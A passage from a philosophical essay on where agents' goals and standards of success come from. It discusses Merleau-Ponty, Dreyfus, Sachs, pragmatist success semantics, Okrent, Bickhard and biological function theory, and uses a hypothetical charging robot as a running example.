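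Kelly relies more on a later patient, known as D.F., who lost most of her ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale tested her with an upright disc whose slot they set at random on each trial to 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. When they asked D.F. to describe the angle, or to turn a second slot to match it, her answers had little to do with the real angle. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot, starting from an arm's length away, she did so accurately, and video recordings showed her hand beginning to turn the right way as soon as it moved. Milner and Goodale concluded that the brain processes visual information in two streams, one for judging what is there and the other for acting on it.

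D.F. later found a way to report the angle. She would start to post the card, stop at the last moment and give the angle of her hand as the slot's angle. Kelly suspects that if someone then turned the slot, she would keep reporting the old angle, whereas her hand follows the slot when she posts the card. He reports no test of this.

Researchers still disagree about how independent D.F.'s skill is. The psychologist Thomas Schenk reported in 2012 that her grip no longer matched the size of an object when there was nothing for her fingers to touch at the end of the reach. Milner and Goodale replied that reaching for something that is never there is only miming, which draws on the kind of vision she has lost. If Schenk is right, her skill depends on learning by touch how earlier reaches went, so success and failure would matter even more to it than Kelly supposes.

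The posting task is a good example of activity that responds to how things are without any judgment that they are that way. But it doesn't show that the body supplies the goal. D.F. was trying to get the card through the slot because the experimenters had asked her to.

Kelly also argues that a person reaches for the cup itself, not only for the place where it appears to be. You can still point to the corner where a stolen table stood. But if you hallucinate a mug and your hand closes on air, nobody would say that you grasped the mug's location, because a grasp without an object has failed altogether. Kelly supports this with a 1994 experiment by Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor. People who reached for a real object shaped their grip to fit it. When they mimed reaching for an object they remembered, they still opened their hands wider for larger things, but their grip formed differently.

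Neither point quite settles the matter. What people would say about the hallucinated mug may only reflect the meaning of the word "grasp". The experiment makes it unlikely that people aim at a bare location, but it compared objects in view with absent ones, and an object in view also appears to be somewhere.

### Dreyfus on skill without represented goals

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence from the 1960s, turned Merleau-Ponty's descriptions into a theory of skill, which he illustrates with an adult learning to drive. The novice follows a rule, such as changing gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. Later he listens to the engine to judge when to change gear. A competent driver has to choose for himself which features of a situation matter, and he feels responsible for the result, so a skid leaves him shaken. A proficient driver sees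 at once that he is taking a bend too fast but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert slows down without having to decide.

Dreyfus thinks experts act without having their goals in mind, even unconsciously. A good tennis player feels her arm going up and the racket moving to the right angle, which relieves a sense that something about the situation is not yet right. The stroke can succeed or fail, but according to Dreyfus she needs no representation of what would make it succeed. He and his brother Stuart tested a similar claim about chess with Julio Kaplan, a former international junior champion. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master while playing at five seconds a move and adding up numbers given to him at about one a second. This is good evidence that he didn't need to work out his plans consciously, but much weaker evidence that nothing in his brain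 represented a plan.

Other admirers of Merleau-Ponty allow for representations. Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, argue that motor intentionality uses inner states that reliably indicate particular stimuli, bind sensory information and guide behaviour. If they are right, a movement can succeed or fail by the standard Merleau-Ponty describes whether or not the brain represents the goal.

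Dreyfus borrows Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble to show that a system can arrive at a result without representing it. Each bit of the film responds only to the forces next to it, and the whole film forms a sphere. The comparison is awkward for a theory of success and failure, because a bubble that bursts before it becomes round hasn't failed at anything. If the tennis player is like the bubble, her body moves towards an equilibrium, but it is unclear why reaching it should count as success. Something must distinguish her from the bubble, and the obvious candidate is the tension she feels.

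Skills also change what people perceive. Merleau-Ponty calls this connection the *intentional arc*, and Dreyfus explains it with a chair. A chair looks like something to sit on partly because of how human knees bend, and it would not look that way to a flamingo. It also looks that way because people have learned to sit, and because some of them grew up where people sit on chairs. As someone gets better at dealing with things, she sees finer differences in what they invite her to do, and responding to those differences improves her skill further.

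Dreyfus thought this account of skill counted against artificial intelligence in two ways. Programs that apply explicit rules resemble novices, and he argued that expertise doesn't consist in applying the same rules faster. Neural networks, which learn from examples, looked more promising to him, but in the 1990s he raised a different problem about them. Everything resembles everything else in countless respects, so a trained network may sort a new case in a way its designer didn't expect. As in Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, we can then ask whether the network has failed to generalise or was using a different classification all along.

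People mostly agree about what is similar to what, and Dreyfus attributes much of this agreement to their bodies. They have similar brains. Their bodies also determine what they encounter early and often, since a child handles many things within reach and few that are too big or too far away. And they share a measure of success, which Dreyfus, following Merleau-Ponty, takes to be the sense of equilibrium that comes from coping well. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a researcher defines what counts as success. Dreyfus concluded that networks would not acquire human skills until someone put them into robots with bodies like ours.

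This has not held up well as a prediction about what machines can do. Language models group things in recognisably human ways without having bodies, although they learned to do so from text written by people who have them. But who defines success doesn't depend on how capable the machine is. Dreyfus also didn't think every skill requires a human body. He allowed that a disembodied being could master chess on an imagined board if it could somehow perceive positions and act to change them.

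### Two kinds of intentionality

Brandom holds that only communities have original intentionality. Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus find a directedness in movement that seems not to need a community. Sachs (2014), in *Discursive and Somatic Intentionality*, tries to keep both ideas by distinguishing *discursive* intentionality, which belongs to talking and judging, from *somatic* intentionality, which belongs to the living body as it perceives and handles things. He largely accepts Brandom's account of discursive intentionality.

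Sachs's argument begins with the worry that if only other judgments could constrain a judgment, thought would have no contact with a world that people discover rather than invent. The philosopher John McDowell calls this "frictionless spinning in a void". Sachs thinks the world must do more to constrain thought than cause things to happen in the sense organs. Syndicate's *Two Connected Philosophical Puzzles*, a symposium on the book in which he developed his view, discusses his example of iron bars that have inexplicably acquired reason. Iron reliably responds to oxygen by rusting. As Sachs reads Brandom, bars that could apply the concept of oxygen to their own rusting would be making observations, even though they perceive nothing and do nothing. One contributor, Ramirez, replies on Brandom's behalf that observers need a disposition to make reports, which already requires a body able to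 look in the right direction. Sachs partly accepts this but asks why such bodily abilities shouldn't count as intentional in their own right.

In his view, they are intentional because they can go well or badly. In *Somatic Intentionality and Habitual Normativity in Merleau-Ponty's Account of Lived Embodiment*, a chapter of the same book, Sachs (2014) draws on Merleau-Ponty for a standard he calls *habitual normativity*. Habits of dealing with objects succeed or fail by degrees. A person carrying a full cup may spill nothing, a few drops or most of it. How well she does depends on how her habits suit the cup, so the standard belongs to the relation between an organism and its environment, and nobody creates it by holding her to account.

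The standards people create can diverge from bodily success and failure. A guest may hold her teacup exactly as her hosts think proper and still spill the tea, while another may hold it like a mug, to general disapproval, and spill nothing. Sachs thinks the two kinds of standard constrain people in different dimensions, although they are too closely interwoven in ordinary human life for anyone to separate them in practice.

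Judgments about the world need both discursive and bodily intentionality. To judge that a cup is full, a person needs concepts and, on Brandom's account, a community. She also needs a body that deals with cups, or her judgment would not be connected to any particular thing. Sachs holds that neither kind is a copy of the other. The discursive kind comes first in the order of understanding, because philosophers discovered the bodily kind by noticing what accounts of judgment left out. The bodily kind may still have come first in evolution and in each person's childhood.

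Sachs denies that bodily success justifies a judgment. If it did, he would be committed to what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the Myth of the Given, the idea that bare experience can support knowledge without relying on any concepts a person has learned. In the Syndicate symposium, Buccella and Springle ask how somatic intentionality constrains judgment if it does so neither as a mere cause nor as a reason. Sachs admits that his book doesn't explain this and sketches an answer based on Donald Davidson's work. Two people dealing with the same thing can each keep track of how the other responds to it. By comparing their responses, they learn to separate what belongs to the thing from what belongs to their own point of view. On this account, objective judgment requires both bodily skill and other people.

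Sachs also gives up part of his original theory. Mark Lance had objected that if every perceptual judgment used two separate capacities, perceiving would be like chessboxing, a sport in which competitors alternate rounds of chess and boxing. Sachs accepts that this refutes the book's account and now speaks of two dimensions of intentionality. The concession changes his view of how the two combine in human judgment, but not his claim that a habit can go well or badly when nobody is keeping track, which is the claim that matters for whether an agent can have a standard of its own.

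### Concepts, purposes and training

McDowell would deny that people have a bodily intentionality that is independent of concepts. He thinks that seeing that a cup is within reach already involves the conceptual abilities a person would use to judge that it is, even if she makes no judgment. Dreyfus attacked this view in 2005, and they argued about it for several years. Dreyfus thought that people use concepts only when they stop being absorbed in what they are doing. His example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base when he had time to think about them. McDowell replied that using concepts doesn't require reflection. Knoblauch's thinking interfered with his throwing, but this doesn't show that concepts were absent when he threw well. McDowell said that a dog can catch a frisbee as skilfully as a person, but only the person has a concept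 of what she is doing.

Kelly's discussion of D.F. gives Dreyfus some support. D.F. can't state the angle of the slot, draw it or turn her hand to match it unless she is also moving her hand towards it, so it is hard to find a concept that could be guiding her. But D.F. has a brain injury, and Rasmus Jensen objects that such patients may show what happens when the normal cooperation between thought and movement breaks down, rather than revealing a separate layer that everyone has. Sachs accepts that the two normally work together and claims only that movement doesn't get its directedness from thought.

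In the Syndicate symposium, Eric Morton defends McDowell by pointing out that, for McDowell, people take in facts about the world directly, so thought already has all the contact with the world it needs. Sachs answers that if every use of a concept related a thinker to something in the world, thoughts about numbers, souls and God would need objects in the world too. That is a reason to prefer Sachs's theory for anyone who shares his aim of a sparse, scientific picture of what exists, but McDowell doesn't. McDowell's objection counts seriously against treating human skill as a layer shared with other animals, but it does much less to show that success needs concepts, since a dog without concepts can still miss the frisbee.

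A more damaging doubt concerns where purposes come from. A good distance for seeing the composition of a painting is a bad distance for a restorer looking for cracks in the varnish. An example from Kelly shows the same difficulty, although he uses it to make another point. Two mugs stand in the same position on two breakfast tables, and someone has glued one of them down. A person who wants to drink coffee can pick up the first mug in the ordinary way but needs a crowbar for the second. If she only wanted to steady herself, the glued mug would be the better one to hold. So whether her grip is good depends on her purpose, and she can't learn that purpose from the tension she feels if the tension already depends on it.

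Dreyfus can reply that a purpose may guide someone without her representing it. The expert responds to each situation in ways that have worked before, and so achieves her earlier aims without keeping them in mind. This explains how skilled action can be purposeful without a plan. But a response "worked before" only if it served those earlier aims, and their source still has to be explained. The tennis player, for example, took up the game because she wanted to play it. Merleau-Ponty's tendency towards a better grip is a purpose of a sort, but it is too general to determine whether someone should be looking at a painting's composition or its varnish. His account explains error sensitivity well, and it explains a good deal about how an action should go but much less about what the action is for.

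People learn most of their bodily habits from others, so it may seem that the community still decides what counts as success. Dreyfus points out that a chair doesn't invite sitting in a culture where people sit on the floor, and that only people with experience of mailboxes see them as places to post letters. Sachs can accept this, since teaching someone a habit is different from deciding whether it works. Parents teach a child to lift a cup by its handle, but the child burns her fingers on the hot side whatever they think. The reply works less well for the mailbox, because posting a letter requires a postal service, even though D.F. could get a card through a slot without one. When other people help to define an act, the body's standard covers only part of what counts as success.

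### Whether a poor grip has to be felt

The account's implications for machines depend on whether failure lies in the feeling of a poor grip or in the poor grip itself. Merleau-Ponty and Sachs both describe a form of consciousness without self-consciousness. Someone absorbed in reaching for a cup experiences the cup and her hold on it, but she isn't thinking about herself or making a judgment about the cup. Sachs calls this level of experience *pre-personal* and distinguishes it from *sub-personal* processes, the brain processes that explain how she manages the movement. He defines somatic intentionality as pre-personal. A robot hand that adjusted its hold on a cup without experiencing anything would therefore have only sub-personal processes, however well it corrected its errors.

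Some of Dreyfus's own examples make this requirement look too strong. Flight instructors used to teach student pilots a fixed order for scanning their instruments, and believed they followed it themselves. When Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flights, they found that the instructors followed no fixed order and didn't know how they were scanning. Their scanning could still have gone well or badly, but if it had a standard, that standard didn't come from any feeling they noticed. A defender of Merleau-Ponty could say that they felt something without attending to it, but that would be hard to check.

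Dropping the requirement brings back the problem of the soap bubble, because the player's felt tension seemed to distinguish her from the bubble. In the Syndicate symposium, Sachs draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who studies great apes. An ape that strips the leaves from a twig to fish for termites has to register how its situation differs from the one it wants, and it can try something else when a method fails. Tomasello describes an agent as a control system that has goals, attends to what is relevant to them and chooses actions that fulfil them. A bubble doesn't fit this description, but a machine could in principle, since the description doesn't mention experience. That is hard to reconcile with Sachs's earlier insistence on consciousness.

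The phenomenological account also takes the agent's goals as given and doesn't explain what makes them the agent's own. Buccella and Springle have a similar complaint about Merleau-Ponty. They think that appealing to a primitive bodily sense of when things are going wrong leaves it mysterious where the standard for success and failure comes from, and that biological function would be a much more intelligible source.

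## The pragmatist account of how successful action gives goals their content

A person may be able to tell from the tension in her hand that her grip on a cup is poor, but the tension doesn't determine whether she wanted to drink from the cup or steady herself on it. Pragmatism, a tradition that began in the United States in the 1870s, explains thoughts by the part they play in action. Pragmatists therefore try to work out what a state is about from the circumstances in which acting on it succeeds. If they can do this, a goal could have content without a community to interpret it.

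### Dewey and the interrupted activity

The American philosopher John Dewey set out an early version of the idea in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), which criticised psychologists for dividing behaviour into a stimulus, a process in the brain and a response. Their standard example was a child who sees a candle flame, reaches for it, burns her fingers and pulls back. They thought the light was a stimulus that made her reach, and the burn was a new stimulus that made her pull back.

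Dewey objected that the child is already acting when the episode begins, because she is looking, which involves moving her head and eyes. The looking then guides her arm all the way to the flame, and the reaching keeps her eyes on it. He calls this a *coordination* and describes it as a circuit instead of an arc. If the sight of the flame only set her arm going and never held it back, the reach would be "for anything or nothing, not for the particular object seen". This suggests that we can determine what a reach is directed at by asking what controls it along the way. The burn completes the same circuit by changing what the child sees, so that next time she sees a light that will hurt if she touches it.

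When a coordination has become a habit, its end is built into the means, and the person doesn't notice a stimulus and a response. Someone walking across a room doesn't treat each contact with the floor as a signal to take another step. Dewey thinks the distinction between them matters to the agent only when the activity runs into trouble. Suppose a child has found bright things sometimes fun to play with, sometimes good to eat and sometimes painful. She starts to reach for a light but also holds back, so she examines it to find out what kind of light it is and decide whether to reach. Mead (1900) restates the point in *Suggestions Toward A Theory of the Philosophical Disciplines*, where he says that people attend to a bare sensation only when they can no longer rely on what the object used to mean to them.

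So an interrupted activity creates a problem, and the solution is whatever lets the activity continue to a successful end. But the child's hesitation would also stop if she fell asleep, which would not be a solution. To exclude such cases, Dewey has to say what the activity was for. He describes stimulus and response by their roles in reaching an end, but he applies the same description to a hen sitting on her eggs, a plant producing seed and a harvesting machine that ties cut grain into bundles. In a footnote he leaves open whether any of these ends is real, because his argument only requires that we regard the sequence *as if* it had an end. Dewey therefore explains how trouble in an activity can lead to its correction, but he takes the activity's end for granted.

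### Success semantics

The philosopher Frank Ramsey made a more exact proposal in *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore. A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar stops eating them. We might say that it believes they are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them. This behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful if and only if *p* could be called a belief that *p*, and that the belief is true if *p*. He offered this only for simple beliefs like the chicken's, and spent the rest of his paper on beliefs that people express in words.

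J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990, in a theory known as *success semantics*. His definition is roughly this:

- A belief has the truth condition *p* if, for any desire, *p* guarantees that the action which the belief and that desire would together cause will fulfil that desire.

Suppose a cleaning robot has an inner state, L, that makes it turn left to reach its charger when its battery is low. On the pragmatist account, L means that the charger is on the left, because only then does turning left get the robot there. If someone has moved the charger to the right, L is false. A smudge on the camera may have caused L, but L is not about smudges, because a smudge would not make the left turn succeed. The account can therefore explain how a state can be mistaken.

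The words "for any desire" also matter. Suppose the robot has a mopping mode in which it has to keep its wet pad away from the charger. If L makes it turn left when its battery is low but right when it is mopping, both turns succeed under the same condition, that the charger is on the left. That is a good reason to treat L as information about the charger. If L only produced left turns, it would be hard to distinguish from a command to turn left.

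Most actions depend on several beliefs. Someone who goes to the kitchen for cookies may be right that the cookies are in the cupboard but wrong about where the cupboard is. Defenders of the theory answer that each belief also contributes to many other actions, in combination with different beliefs. We can work out what each belief contributes the way we solve simultaneous equations.

Unforeseen obstacles are a more serious difficulty. Someone who wants cookies may have only true beliefs and still go without because the cupboard has been locked. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will physically prevent them from succeeding, and that this was her false belief. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, argues that the reply fails on either reading. If Whyte means a belief that people need in order to act, there may be no such belief. People can act as long as they don't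 believe there is an obstacle, and they often try things that they think may fail. If he means whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then true beliefs lead to success by definition, and the theory explains nothing.

Nanay's version covers only the states that directly guide a movement, and it requires only that success be more likely when those states are correct. To pick up an apple, a person must represent its position, size and weight. Getting these right improves her chances regardless of what else she believes. To distinguish these states from beliefs, Nanay uses a demonstration in which people throw a ball at a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first, then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. He argues that their beliefs about where the basket is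 don't change while they relearn, so some other state must be guiding the throw.

This makes the theory more modest, but it still counts too much as content. As Nanay says, an apple might explode when someone touches it. The absence of explosives therefore also makes a successful grasp more likely, but it isn't part of what guides the person's hand. To exclude it, Nanay needs an independent way to tell which helpful conditions the state represents. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, likewise holds that Nanay's revision doesn't solve the theory's problems.

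### What a desire is for

Success semantics explains what a belief is about only if we already know what the accompanying desire is for. If we define a desire's content in the obvious way, as the outcome the desire would bring about if the accompanying beliefs were true, then the definitions of belief content and desire content depend on each other. When the robot turns left, both definitions are satisfied whether it wants to reach the charger and believes the charger is on the left, or wants to get away from the charger and believes the charger is on the right.

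Whyte tried to escape the circle with *basic* desires, whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. A basic desire is for an outcome that would both stop the desire from influencing what the agent does and make her more likely to act the same way the next time she has it. Eating cherries does both for a desire to eat cherries. A hard blow to the stomach may also end the desire, but it doesn't encourage her to repeat whatever led to the blow.

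Suppose our robot becomes more likely to reuse a route after it leads to the charger. Reaching the charger then ends the robot's search and reinforces the route, whereas getting away from the charger does neither. This rules out the reversed interpretation. The account also implies that a robot running a fixed program has no basic desires, because nothing that happens to it changes what it will do next time.

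Whyte himself noticed counterexamples. A woman wants to own some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag without her noticing. Her desire is fulfilled, but this reinforces nothing. She also wants to eat real cherries, because she thinks they are healthier, and a convincing imitation satisfies her. This reinforces her desire, but she hasn't got what she wanted. Whyte replied that the outcome she desires is the one that would still satisfy and reinforce her desire however much her perception improved. With a better sense of taste, she would reject the imitation.

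Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the woman wants. Whyte could count any increase in her ability to tell things apart as an improvement. But whether she would still be satisfied if she could distinguish subatomic particles seems irrelevant to whether she wants cherries. A finer palate might also make her want only cherries of a particular acidity, which would change her original desire rather than reveal it.

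The theory does better if it starts from simpler motives, such as hunger, thirst and itches. An infant who likes the taste of cherries can enjoy it without having any belief about whether she is tasting it. Her inclination is for the taste, so an imitation flavour fulfils it completely. Her simplest beliefs are about what will produce the taste. These beliefs give content to further desires, which give content to further beliefs.

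This avoids the counterexamples, but only by making the earliest goals concern the agent's own inner states. If the infant's brain were in a vat, connected to a program that produced the same sensations, its inclinations would be fulfilled just as well, and its simplest beliefs would be about the program. By the same reasoning, the robot's goal is a full reading on its battery gauge. If the gauge stuck at "full", the robot would succeed even as its battery ran down.

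### Charger, voltage source or patterned mat?

Suppose the charger stands on a patterned mat, which the robot looks for with its camera. Every successful trip then ends at the charger, at a source of the right voltage and on the mat. All three regularly end the search and reinforce the route, so Whyte's account doesn't determine which of them is the robot's goal.

We can learn more by separating things that usually go together. The table shows what we would expect from each goal in two tests, assuming the robot can detect the relevant differences.

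| Possible goal | Someone moves the mat away from the charger | Someone unplugs the charger at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The mat | It stops on the mat | It stays on the mat |
| The charger | It keeps looking until it finds the charger | It stays at the charger |
| A source of the right voltage | It keeps looking until it finds the charger | It leaves to look for another source |

One trial isn't enough to show what a robot's goal is, because a robot that stops on a bare mat may have mistaken it for the charger. Its later actions are better evidence. If it leaves when no current arrives, and relies less on the pattern in future, the mat was only a clue to the charger. If it stays and returns the next day, there is little reason to say it was looking for anything else. But repeated tests can also teach the robot a new goal, so they may not reveal the one it started with.

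No series of tests can rule out contrived goals, such as reaching the charger until the end of the year and the mat after that. Brandom's gerrymandering argument drew its force from this. Looking inside the robot helps, since if it has no clock or calendar, nothing in it could make its behaviour change on that date. This isn't a complete answer, because we still have to decide which parts are working properly and which are faulty, and that already requires a standard.

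Some uncertainty about a goal's content may remain even after every test. In Nanay's example, Judy slaps Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents where the man's face is, not who he is, so it is the same whichever name we use. Nanay accepts this because Judy's other beliefs and intentions can represent who he is. The robot's goal can be equally coarse, just as the frog's goal can fail to distinguish "fly" from "food". But "the charger" and "a source of the right voltage" can be told apart, because reaching an unplugged charger would count as success only under the first description.

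### Okrent's goals without beliefs

Whyte had to explain the content of desires before he could explain the content of beliefs. The American philosopher Mark Okrent starts with goal-directed behaviour instead. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his *Rational Animals* (2007) argues that behaviour can have a goal even when no belief or desire guides it, and that the aboutness of mental states depends on the goals of behaviour.

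In his view, an action has a goal only as part of a system of goals, much as the number six exists only in a series, between five and seven. A frog's snap has the goal of catching a fly because frogs stay alive partly by catching flies, they usually catch them by snapping, and this frog snaps because it has reached that stage in the process. An organism's most basic goal is to maintain its characteristic form of organised activity, which may include reproducing as well as surviving. The standard for success comes from how frogs typically live, so an individual frog can fail to meet it every time it snaps.

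Okrent then adds rationality in steps, which he develops further in his later book *Nature and Normativity* (2018). A bacterium adjusts to its surroundings but can't learn from its mistakes. Some animals can learn from theirs through rewards and punishments, though they may draw the wrong lesson. An *instrumentally rational* animal can also work out what things are like and what would happen if it acted, so it can reach its goals in ways that neither it nor its ancestors have tried. Okrent attributes beliefs and desires only to instrumentally rational animals. The content of a desire is the goal of the action, and the content of a belief is the condition under which the action would succeed. This is close to success semantics, except that the goal comes from the animal's way of life and so doesn't depend on its beliefs.

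Language makes content more precise. Suppose someone shouts "rhino" to tell her group about a dead rhino over the hill. The shout is true if there is a dead rhino nearby, because the group's expedition can succeed only if there is one. Okrent thinks thoughts would be much vaguer without language. A community can therefore give people the finely detailed content that interests Brandom without having to create their goals from nothing.

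The reviewer of *Rational Animals* doubts that Okrent has explained what beliefs and desires are. If a state has its content only because of its role in explaining action, an ape seems to have beliefs only to the extent that people are inclined to explain its behaviour by citing beliefs. The reviewer also thinks Okrent gives beliefs and desires too large a role. A tennis player returning a ball adapts to her opponent in a flexible and perhaps unique way, but she doesn't seem to infer anything about her opponent's beliefs. Merleau-Ponty's account of skill fits this case better.

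In a review of the later book, Justin Garson objects that Okrent's description of organisms also fits a candle flame. If you blow gently on a flame, it changes in a way that keeps it burning, but there is no right or wrong way for a flame to behave. Some philosophers have responded to this kind of problem by making goals depend on how scientists analyse a system. Okrent can't do this, because he wants to use goals to explain how there can be scientists who give explanations.

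Garson also objects that, on accounts like Okrent's, if a mouse's behaviour is directed at eating cheese, and eating cheese always leads to defecating, then the behaviour is also directed at defecating. Appealing to the mouse's survival doesn't show which is the goal, since the mouse needs to do both to stay alive. It would help more to consider a case where the two outcomes separate. A mouse that had defecated without finding the cheese would presumably keep looking for it. But this would identify the goal by what controls the mouse's search, as Dewey's circuit would suggest, rather than by how the search helps the mouse survive.

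### Bickhard and errors that a system can detect

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, gives error a more central role. He argues that representation can't fundamentally consist of codes. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S only for people who already know about the dots, the letter and the connection between them. Natural correlations don't explain representation either. When someone sees a table, her brain activity is causally connected with the table, but also with the light reaching her eyes and the sunlight that grew the wood. Nothing in these connections makes the brain activity about the table rather than the light or the sunlight.

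On Bickhard's *interactive model*, content comes from what a system anticipates. A frog may have two flies and a worm within reach. Its inner states indicate that flicking its tongue in one direction would lead to eating, and so would flicking it in another. Each indication is false if the frog flicks its tongue that way and gets nothing to eat. Detecting a fly only distinguishes this situation from others, and doesn't represent anything until it leads the frog to anticipate what would follow if it acted.

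Bickhard's account is partly an answer to an old sceptical argument. Nobody can step outside her own mind to compare her thoughts with the world, so it seems that nobody can discover her own errors. Bickhard thinks the argument deserves an answer, because a creature that couldn't detect its errors couldn't learn from them. He proposes that the creature compares what happens inside it when it acts with what it was prepared for. It has access to both, but the result of acting depends partly on the world. He calls a mistake that a creature can discover this way *system-detectable error*, and he tests theories of representation by whether they can account for it.

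The robot at its charger could meet this test as follows.

1. Its camera puts it into state L.
2. L indicates that if the robot turns left and drives forward, current will flow into its battery.
3. The robot turns left and drives forward, but no current flows.
4. The mismatch cancels L and starts a new search.

No engineer has to compare L with the layout of the room. Bickhard accepts what this implies for artificial systems. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, he argues that content can arise from parts that represent nothing, through fairly simple principles of organisation.

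The model also helps with the case of the charger and the mat. Bickhard borrows the psychologist Jean Piaget's example of a child learning about a toy block. She can turn it over to see the back, chew it, or put it in a box and get it out again. Each possibility leads to the others, and they all remain after most things she could do to the block, but not if she burns it. A robot that could reach its charger from any direction, and find it again after leaving the room, would have a similar network of anticipations. It would be easier to say that this robot represents its charger than to say the same of a robot that could only follow a pattern across the floor.

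When an anticipation fails, the robot learns that something was wrong with its indication, but not whether the charger moved, lost power or collected dirt on its contacts. More importantly, an anticipation can be wrong without the robot failing to reach a goal. If the robot expects a weak current and gets a strong one, its anticipation was false, but its search has gone well. A weather-forecasting program that checks its predictions against the next day's rainfall also detects its own errors, but it isn't trying to bring about the rainfall it predicts. Something else has to determine which anticipated outcomes a system is trying to bring about.

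Bickhard answers that the outcomes that matter are those that help keep the system in existence. He starts from a bacterium that swims when the sugar concentration around it is rising and tumbles when it is falling. Swimming helps keep the bacterium alive only if the surroundings are suitable, so swimming presupposes that they are. If some other substance sets off its sugar detectors without feeding it, the presupposition is false. The bacterium cannot detect this, so its mistake depends on what it needs, not on its detecting an error.

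Gładziejewski (2015), in *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, argues that theories of this kind count too many things as representations. He accepts that representations guide action, but thinks they must also correspond to what they represent. His proposal would also help success semantics. The success of the robot's left turn depends on a clear path as much as on the charger's position, but L changes when someone moves the charger and not when someone puts a chair in the way. That correspondence is a reason, beyond what makes the turn succeed, to say that L is about the charger.

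### What these accounts secure and what they borrow

The pragmatists account for error sensitivity better than for any other condition for an intrinsic goal. Dewey explains how trouble in an activity changes what the agent does next, and Bickhard shows how a system can discover a failure without anyone else pointing it out. They only partly account for determinate content. We can use success semantics to identify what L is about once we know that the robot is trying to recharge, and tests that separate the charger from the mat can rule out some rival goals. But these methods work best when there is already a difference between the system working properly and going wrong.

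Pragmatist accounts borrow their standard of success. Whyte takes it from what satisfies and reinforces a desire, while Okrent and Bickhard take it from the way living things keep themselves going. The same sources make a goal the agent's own. An engineer chose what ends the robot's search and what strengthens its habits, so neither its learning nor its error detection makes the goal its own. No engineer gave the frog its need for flies, but Okrent and Bickhard still have to explain why starving is a failure for the frog when going out is not a failure for a candle flame.

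## Where an organism's standard of success comes from

A frog starves if it catches no flies, just as a candle flame goes out when it uses up its wax. Some philosophers who think only the frog has failed look for the difference in its ancestry, since frogs snap at flies today because snapping fed earlier frogs. Others look at how the frog keeps itself alive from one hour to the next. Both groups hope to find a standard of success that doesn't depend on what anyone says about the frog.

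### What natural selection kept the snap for

The appeal to ancestry grew out of the question of what body parts are for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z happens because X is there. Critics soon found counterexamples. In one, by Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices chlorine leaking from a hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas comes out because the leak is there. Wright's definition therefore implies that the leak's function is to let out gas.

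Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this result by appealing to natural selection. A trait's *selected-effect function* is whatever earlier versions of it did that caused natural selection to keep them. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, describe this as the mainstream view and credit it with explaining how a part can malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because hearts exist because they pumped. A trait can even have a function that it nearly always fails to perform. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their tails still have the function of getting them there, because the few that did are the reason sperm exist.

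Millikan used the same idea in 1990 to answer Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. A male hoverfly chases a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Everything hoverflies have done so far fits the rule of intercepting females, but it also fits a contrived rule, such as intercepting females until the end of this year and avoiding them after that. Intercepting females helps explain how the male's ancestors came to have offspring, while the date played no part. On Millikan's view, the standard comes from the explanation of past success rather than from a pattern in past behaviour. A sceptic can still ask what makes one explanation better than a contrived rival, but that doubt applies to science in general.

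Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, including lead pellets that an experimenter rolls past them. They inherited this behavior because it fed their ancestors. A pellet is not food, so snapping at one is a failure, even if the frog never notices.

It is less clear whether the frog has also represented something falsely. Millikan looks at the systems that use the frog's visual state, such as the tongue and the stomach, which did their job in the past only when food was there. So she thinks the state means that there is food, which is false when the frog sees a pellet. Neander looks at the job of the visual system itself, which was to respond to small, dark, moving things. Since the pellet is one of these, she thinks the frog has seen correctly, even though it gets no food.

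Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives a reason to expect such disagreements. A frog's snap leads to a fly in its mouth and then to food in its stomach. If the food helped earlier frogs to breed, so did catching the fly, and Okasha thinks that calling one of these effects *the* function of the snap is partly a matter of convention.

He also argues that functions differ from goals. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. A behaviour can have both, and they can differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, and an experimenter can use artificial lights to show that they are following the light. But natural selection probably favoured this behaviour for some other benefit, such as avoiding predators. An animal that swims to water of the right brightness and gets eaten there has reached its goal, but its behaviour has not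 fulfilled its function. So we can't always work out what an animal is trying to do from why natural selection favoured its behaviour.

Fred Dretske thought that a standard inherited from ancestors was not yet the individual's own. One of his examples is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers turn from red to white in midsummer, when the hummingbirds that pollinate it leave and the hawkmoths stay. Natural selection explains why there are plants that change colour like this, but no individual plant learned to do so during its life.

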